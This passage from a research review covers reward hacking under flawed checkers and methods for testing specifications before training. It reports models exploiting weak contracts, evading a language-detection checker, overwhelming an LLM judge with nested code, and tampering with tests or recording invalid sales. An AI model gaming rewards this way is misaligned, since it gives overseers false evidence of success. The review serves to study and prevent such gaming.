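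Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

When training would otherwise have levelled off, using a correct checker on every tenth step prevented most of the loss in performance. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

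### Errors in a real test suite

Errors that occur naturally may be harder to exploit than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two test suites for the same 250 MBPP tasks, keeping everything else the same. The original suite had about three tests per task, and the other replaced these with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, had five runs of 400 steps under each suite.

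The original suite gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter suite. When the extra tests were used to score both groups of models on held-out tasks, the models trained with the stricter suite were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

The model also didn't shift towards writing programs that exploit the loopholes. Among the programs that earned a reward from the original suite, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share of false positives didn't grow in two other small models trained for 800 steps either, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

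Some of these false positives came from faults in the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 from the main model and found that about 48% were wrong programs (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Causes of the others included extra tests that rejected correct code, used an input the task didn't allow, or hit a time limit.

The steady share fits the earlier calculation, in which shortcuts and correct programs earn the same reward and become more common together. It also suggests that training mostly reinforced mistakes the models already made. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as trained models did for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors.

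Training on the original suite may still have done some harm on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. The main model ended 1.6 points worse on these tasks, but the effect depended heavily on a few of them, and a second model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent found a loophole by training against the checker. Gaia2 is a set of tasks from Meta in a simulated smartphone, with apps such as email, calendars and shopping. Its checker takes every action that changes something and compares it with a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

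In search tasks, the agent only has to send the user an answer, so the reward can depend entirely on whether the judge accepts that one message. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill these messages with increasingly complex code. One task was to find the contact with the most events in the user's calendar. The agent's reply consisted mostly of nested "if" statements and did not name a contact, but the judge accepted it. Adding a check on message style stopped the behaviour.

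In a separate test on 450 hand-labelled runs from agents built on various existing models, 99% of the runs the checker accepted were real successes. An agent that trains against a checker may produce messages unlike any in such a sample, so even a very accurate checker can have a weakness that matters in training. Froger and colleagues give one example of the loophole but don't report how often the agent used it.

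### Why the results differ

These experiments leave models free to exploit an error, but they differ in how likely a model is to find one. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each task during training, roughly the number in the first Dafny run if it made eight attempts per task in each of the 13 passes through the data. If a shortcut appears once in 1,000 attempts and works on only one task, the model has about a 10% chance of ever trying it on that task. If the same shortcut works on 100 tasks, the model is almost certain to find it, and each success can make it more common on the other 99.

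Calling a helper function from the contract and starting every answer with "Certainly" are both shortcuts of this general kind. The errors in MBPP seem more task-specific. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one task is unlikely to pass the tests for another, and the 55 genuinely wrong programs in the largest group that Zhang examined were all different.

The effect of a flawed specification also depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. With the stricter tests, about half of the small coding model's training attempts passed, so it had plenty of correct programs to learn from. The untrained Dafny model earned almost no reward, so weak contracts were one of its few sources of full reward. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models that can tamper with their own tests are most likely to succeed at it when honest rewards are scarce.

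A more capable model may need shortcuts less, but it can also find more of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

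A model's existing habits, as well as its capability, affect which shortcuts it tries. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size mostly didn't.

Models also take time to find some loopholes. In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker tests only whether a model labels the examples correctly. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and their measured and true performance began to diverge only after about 250 steps. The flat MBPP results come from small models trained for 400 to 800 steps, so they don't rule out exploitation by larger models or in longer training.

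### From programs to other agents

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checkers for agents that carry out long tasks, so the brief account from Gaia2 is one of the few examples.

Language models also exploit flawed scores in tasks that don't involve code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model short of its sales quota could meet it by recording an invalid sale. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation by an average of 43% in the settings without code and 301% in those with code. The increase may have been larger with code because the models had trained largely on code and mathematics.

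For an agent in a grid, a wrong formula is usually a persistent error too. The faulty "key acquired" formula from earlier rewards the agent for standing next to the key in every episode. Tolerance of random noise therefore gives little reassurance about a reward that comes from a specification. It matters more for the labels, which can contain both random and repeated errors.

Language models and agents in a grid find the gap in a specification differently. A language model starts with habits from its earlier training, while an agent in a grid often starts by moving at random, so the layout matters more for the grid agent. For instance, it always reaches the false reward beside the key before the real one.

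A Dafny program earns its reward once, but an agent in a grid may be able to collect a mistaken reward at every step, as in reward flooding. Discounting can also make a shortcut worth more than the real task. Suppose the formula for "goal" is true one cell too early, and the episode ends there with a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99, stopping on the nineteenth action is worth 0.835, while reaching the real goal on the twentieth would be worth 0.826. In the earlier calculation, correct programs kept a 17% share because they earned as much as the shortcut. Here the shortcut earns slightly more, so the best policy always stops one cell short.

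## Testing a specification before training on it

Tan found the shortcuts in the Dafny experiment by reading the model's programs after training. The contracts that allowed those shortcuts existed before training, so someone could have tested the contracts first.

Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a list. The contract requires the list to be non-empty and the result to be in the list, but nothing else. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the right answer is 5, but the contract also accepts 3, 1 and 4. A program that always returns the first element passes verification, so a model could earn full reward by writing it. The vacuity test described earlier doesn't catch this, because the contract does reject some results, such as 14.

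### Wrong outputs that a contract should reject

The simplest way to test a contract is to check whether it rejects a wrong output. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates such tests automatically for Dafny programs. A language model proposes five inputs for each program, and the pipeline runs the program to get the correct outputs. The model then proposes three wrong outputs for each input, chosen to expose likely gaps in a contract. Another model looks for weaknesses that the tests miss, and the pipeline adds tests for those.

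One of their examples is a program that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Their weak contract has the opposite gap to the one above. It requires the result to be at least as large as every element, but not to be in the list. Both contracts apply only to non-empty lists. This is how they do on the four published tests:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | "In the list" | "At least every element" |
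|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | **Accepts** | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | **Accepts** | Accepts |

The first contract rejects two of the four wrong outputs and the second rejects one. Joined with "and", they reject three. Rejecting the remaining one requires a clause for the empty list, because a contract places no condition on the result when the input doesn't meet its requirement.

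Huang and colleagues use these scores to train a model that writes contracts for existing programs. The model earns 0.05 for output that contains usable code, 0.15 more if it compiles and 0.30 more if the program verifies. The remaining 0.50 is multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. "In the list" would earn 0.75, and the joined contract 0.875. If the reward depended only on verification, both contracts would earn the same amount.

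After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's contracts rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on a test set of longer programs, up from 18.2%. The share of programs that verified on a single attempt nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Stronger contracts can help verification because Dafny checks each part of a program using only the contracts of the parts it calls.

Testing a contract only on wrong outputs isn't enough, because a contract that contradicts itself, such as "the result is in the list and not in the list", rejects all four wrong outputs. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring verification during training, a smaller model's contracts rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs instead of 22.2%, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

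Building 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost only about $250, or five cents per program. But the method needs a program that already works and always gives the same output for the same input. If a program meant to return the largest element returned the first one by mistake, the pipeline would record 3 as the correct output for the example list and might use 5 as a wrong one. An accurate contract for the largest element would then lose marks.

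A computer must also be able to evaluate the contract on a concrete case, which rules out some uses of "for all". In the largest dataset, the pipeline produced usable tests for only 4,663 of 15,906 verified programs, mostly because it couldn't isolate a suitable part of the program.

Another way to produce wrong outputs is to break the program. *KBSpec* (2026) measures Java specifications by making small changes to the code and counting how many of the faulty versions fail verification. Suppose a program should return the largest element of a list. One faulty version might return the smallest element, another might ignore the last element, and a third might add one to the result. A specification that only requires the result to be in the list rules out only the third, so it scores one in three. Each check covers every possible list, but a verifier can also fail because it couldn't find a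 proof, which would make the specification look stronger than it is.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) uses faulty programs to filter training examples. Each example contains generated conditions at points inside a program, and the researchers keep it only if the conditions hold in the correct program and expose enough of the faults.

### Comparison with a reference

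If someone has already written a good contract, a solver can compare the new one with it over all inputs. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model for writing contracts that compiled and passed the Dafny verifier. The model learned to write weak contracts, leaving out clauses that were hard to prove and including trivial ones such as −1.111 = −1.111. They then added the solver comparison.

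Let P be a contract's requirement on the input and Q its condition on the result. The new contract passes if both of these hold in every case:

1. P_ref ⇒ P_new
2. P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The first means that the new contract covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, for those inputs, the reference accepts every result the new contract accepts.

For the task of finding the largest element, suppose the reference contract requires a non-empty list and a result that is in the list and at least as large as every element. The contract "in the list" passes the first check because it also requires a non-empty list. In the second check, the solver looks for a non-empty list and a result that is in the list but smaller than some element. The list 1, 3 with the result 1 is a counterexample, so the contract fails.

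The first check catches contracts that cover too few inputs. For example, a contract that has the right condition on the result but applies only to lists with one element passes the second check and fails the first, because the reference also covers longer lists. A contract with a contradictory condition on the result would pass both checks if its P were right, since a false statement implies anything, so the program must still pass verification.

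For a model with 14 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues report these results on programs held back from training:

| Training | Contracts that verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then rewarded for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then rewarded for verification and comparison | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone added almost 30 points to the first figure and only 3 to the second. Among the contracts that verified, the share that matched the reference fell from about 54% to 40%, but with the comparison it rose to 64%.

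The drawback is that someone has to write the references. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two computer scientists spent about 220 hours writing specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Yan and colleagues instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references, so these may have gaps too. One program searches a grid for a princess, and Claude's contract covered only grids that contain one. The trained model's contract also covered grids without a princess, so a model can still improve on its reference under this comparison.

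Comparison with a reference contract stops rewarding further improvement once the new contract is strong enough. Huang and colleagues describe a program that reports whether an item is in a collection. The reference contract required a matching item to exist whenever the program answered "yes", but placed no condition on "no", and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained by comparison with references added a condition for the first item only. Its contract earned full reward and rejected five of the eight. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote a condition covering every item, and its contract rejected all eight.

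### Searching for answers that a checker wrongly accepts

A contract is often only part of the checker. Other code may extract the answer from the model's text, convert it to a number or run the tests, and that code can have bugs even when the contract is correct.

Fuzzing looks for such faults by feeding a program many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes checkers for maths answers, code and JSON tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Its fuzzer modifies answers to simple tasks and gives each modified answer to two checkers, one stricter than the other. A person can then inspect the answers on which the checkers disagree.

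If the task is to find the largest element of a list, the fuzzer might try the first element, the smallest element and the sum of the list as answers. A contract that only requires the answer to be in the list would accept the first two for the example list, and a stricter contract would reject them. The fuzzer could also change the text around the answer. One of Ray's faulty checkers takes the first number it finds, so it would accept "5 is in the list, but the answer is 3".

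The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray planted the faults and designed the wrong answers to trigger them, so these figures don't measure how common such faults are. The method can still guide repairs. Requiring a marked final answer cut the error rate for maths from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching removed the remaining errors. For code, ignoring printed text and checking the return value cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

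Ray also tested how easily a simple learning algorithm would find the faults. The algorithm chose among ready-made answers, and its only feedback was the checker's reward. With the faulty maths checker, its average reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly one would find the same faults.

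Ray ran some of the maths cases through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All ten gave the right number in a sentence but not in the required final-answer format, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be.

The experiments need no GPU, but they need a stricter checker or known right answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids using a second checker by changing correct answers in ways that are certain to either keep them correct or make them wrong. For example, adding a full stop to a correct maths answer leaves it correct, while adding 1 to a correct whole-number answer makes it wrong.

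Xin tested four checkers on answers altered in 43 ways, collecting 307,420 verdicts. Each checker accepted between 54% and 95% of the altered answers that were still correct. With math-verify's default settings, 93% of the wrong rejections came from spaces and punctuation, which should be much easier to fix than problems with mathematical notation.

One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, or 1 part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. If the largest element of a list were 10,000, this checker would accept 10,001, which isn't in the list. Its overall error rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, but that average doesn't show that the errors are completely predictable from the size of the right answer.

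The same checker gave no verdict on 13% of the correct answers. A checker that crashes can look strict, because a crash can be mistaken for a rejection. In Ray's tests, a JSON checker accepted none of the 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. Tests therefore need to count failures to give a verdict separately from rejections.

### Ratings and second translations

When there is no working program or reference, a language model can compare the contract with the English description. Tan filtered the Dafny tasks this way. A competent model would probably detect that "in the list" leaves out "largest", but it may miss a subtler gap, especially if it interprets the description the same way as the model that wrote the contract. A person can make the comparison instead, as in ARM-FM, but this takes more time.

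A more demanding version has two models translate the description separately and a solver compare the translations. If one model requires only that the result be in the list, and the other also requires it to be at least as large as every element, the solver finds a case where they disagree, such as the list 1, 3 with the result 1. Someone who can't read formal logic can still say that 1 is the wrong answer.

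*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this with the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood values. One model turned the text into a Dafny specification. A second model, which did not see the first model's limits, wrote a program from the same text to decide who was eligible. The Dafny verifier then checked whether the program matched the specification.

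In an earlier version, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt. Neither model had interpreted the text itself, so this was weak evidence that they would agree on its meaning. When the models interpreted the text themselves, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 59.3% of the documents. The newer GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini agreed on 34.4%, and they gave contradictory limits for the same quantity in 42.7% of the documents.

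Some of this disagreement comes from the prompts. Maji told the first model to follow the wording exactly and the second to infer what the doctors meant, so the figures aren't error rates. The newer models may disagree more partly because they follow their instructions more closely.

Agreement can also be misleading. In one case, the second model's program called the first model's specification, much as Tan's model called the helper function. Maji found this by searching the code and removed the case from the count.

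Shared mistakes are harder to find. Suppose each translator leaves out "largest" 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both leave it out in 1% of cases. If the same feature of the description misleads both, they can both leave it out in as many as 10% of cases, and the solver reports that they agree. Using different models as translators may help, but Maji's results don't show how much, because nobody had marked the correct limits.

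### Weak specifications and failed proofs

These methods test one specification at a time. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write specifications in general. They had six models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant. Rocq checks proofs but mostly leaves writing them to the user, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six at proofs, to write them.

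For each specification, Gemini first tries to prove that it accepts the correct outputs, which average about 756 per problem. It then tries to prove that the specification accepts each of ten wrong outputs. If it succeeds for any of them, the specification is too loose. "In the list" would pass the first test but fail the second, because it is easy to prove that 3, a wrong output, is in the example list.

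A successful proof is reliable because Rocq checks it. A failed one may mean that the specification is wrong or only that Gemini couldn't find the proof. To see how often the second happens, Yang and colleagues had experts write and review specifications for all 164 problems, and gave these to Gemini too:

| Author of the specifications | Compiled | Passed the first correct output | Passed all correct outputs |
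|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 75.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 12.2% | 4.3% |

The experts' specifications are probably mostly right, which would make most of their failures failed proofs. Gemini scored 28.0%, but some of the other 72% of its specifications may also be right. The clearest failures are the 22% that didn't compile. Of those that compiled, 36% accepted every correct output, slightly more than for the experts, although the specifications that compiled may have been for easier problems.

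Looseness was rare by this measure. Across the six models, 107 specifications passed all the correct outputs, and Gemini didn't prove that any of them accepted a wrong one. This is fairly good evidence that they weren't loose, because Gemini had already proved hundreds of similar statements about each of them. But Gemini skipped the proof whenever it judged that the specification would reject the output, and that judgement could be wrong.

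Proving that two specifications are equivalent was harder still. For 29 problems, an expert's specification and a model's had both passed, but Gemini proved only nine of the pairs equivalent. For three more, it proved one direction, and the researchers found by hand that these pairs were equivalent. A good specification can therefore fail a comparison with a reference, particularly in a language with less automation than Dafny.

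The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better than these figures suggest, especially at proofs. The study also took substantial resources, including several person-weeks to write the experts' specifications and more than 100,000 proof attempts.

Longer programs are harder. The programs in Huang and colleagues' main test set average 227 lines, and GPT-5.1 produced verified versions of 11.1% of them on one attempt and 22.8% within eight. Its contracts rejected only 19.6% of the wrong outputs on one attempt. A program can fail verification because its contract is wrong or because the model left out a loop invariant that the proof needs, and these low verification rates also don't separate the two.

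The model in Yan and colleagues' experiment may have written loose specifications more because of what it was rewarded for than because it couldn't write good ones. Yang and colleagues asked for a precise specification and didn't send it back for repair. Yan and colleagues trained a model to pass the verifier, and dropping a difficult clause was a reliable way to do that. Repeatedly sending a specification back for repair could create a similar incentive, even without training.

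### Tests for the key and the door

The same methods could test the reward program for the Door Key agent. What follows is an application of them, not a reported experiment.

Take the faulty formula from earlier, which counts the agent as having the key if it is within one cell of it or if the key is absent from the grid. With a wide enough definition of "near", it passed all five of the solver's checks. A few states with known answers expose it:

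| State | Does the agent have the key? | Faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is carrying the key | Yes | True |
| The key is three cells away | No | False |
| The key is in the next cell | No | **True** |
| The agent has dropped the key and walked two cells away | No | False |

The third test serves the same purpose as the output 3 in the list example. The other mistake that passed the solver's checks was using the first door's formulas for the locked door in LockedRoom. Testing a single state where the first door is open and the second is still locked reveals this mistake.

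These tests need an independent record of what is true in each state. In MiniGrid, the simulator tracks what the agent is carrying, so nobody has to label the states. For a robot, a person might have to label them, but labelling twenty states is easier than writing a formula that covers every case. The designer should set some of the tests aside and not use them to repair the specification.

The designer should record one successful run and check that the action masks allow every action in it. With "near" defined as two cells, this check fails because the handling mask forbids a step towards the key. The check would find the trap without training an agent or writing an environment model.

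Fuzzing could then test the rewards. The fuzzer changes the successful run by repeating some actions, adding a wait or stopping early. It plays each new run in the simulator and compares the reward program's total with the environment's own success signal. A run that fails but gets a higher total than the successful one is a counterexample.

Repeating the pick-up and drop actions would expose the key-dropping loop, and waiting beside the key for a long time would expose the bonus of 0.05 per step for being there. Stopping one step before the goal would expose a formula for "goal" that becomes true one cell too soon.

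Starting the fuzzer from a successful run matters because random actions would rarely get the agent through the door, so they would mostly test the first room. Unlike the solver, the fuzzer can use full-length episodes and the real simulator, but it tries only some of the possible runs, so it could easily miss a loophole that requires an unusual sequence of actions.

The designer could use Xin's method to test a labelling function that reads camera images. Dimming the lights shouldn't change whether the function labels a drawer as closed, but pulling the drawer open by a centimetre should.

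Fuzzing also depends on how success is measured. A fuzzer that used the success measure from the humanoid tasks would have counted Eureka's thrown package as a success.
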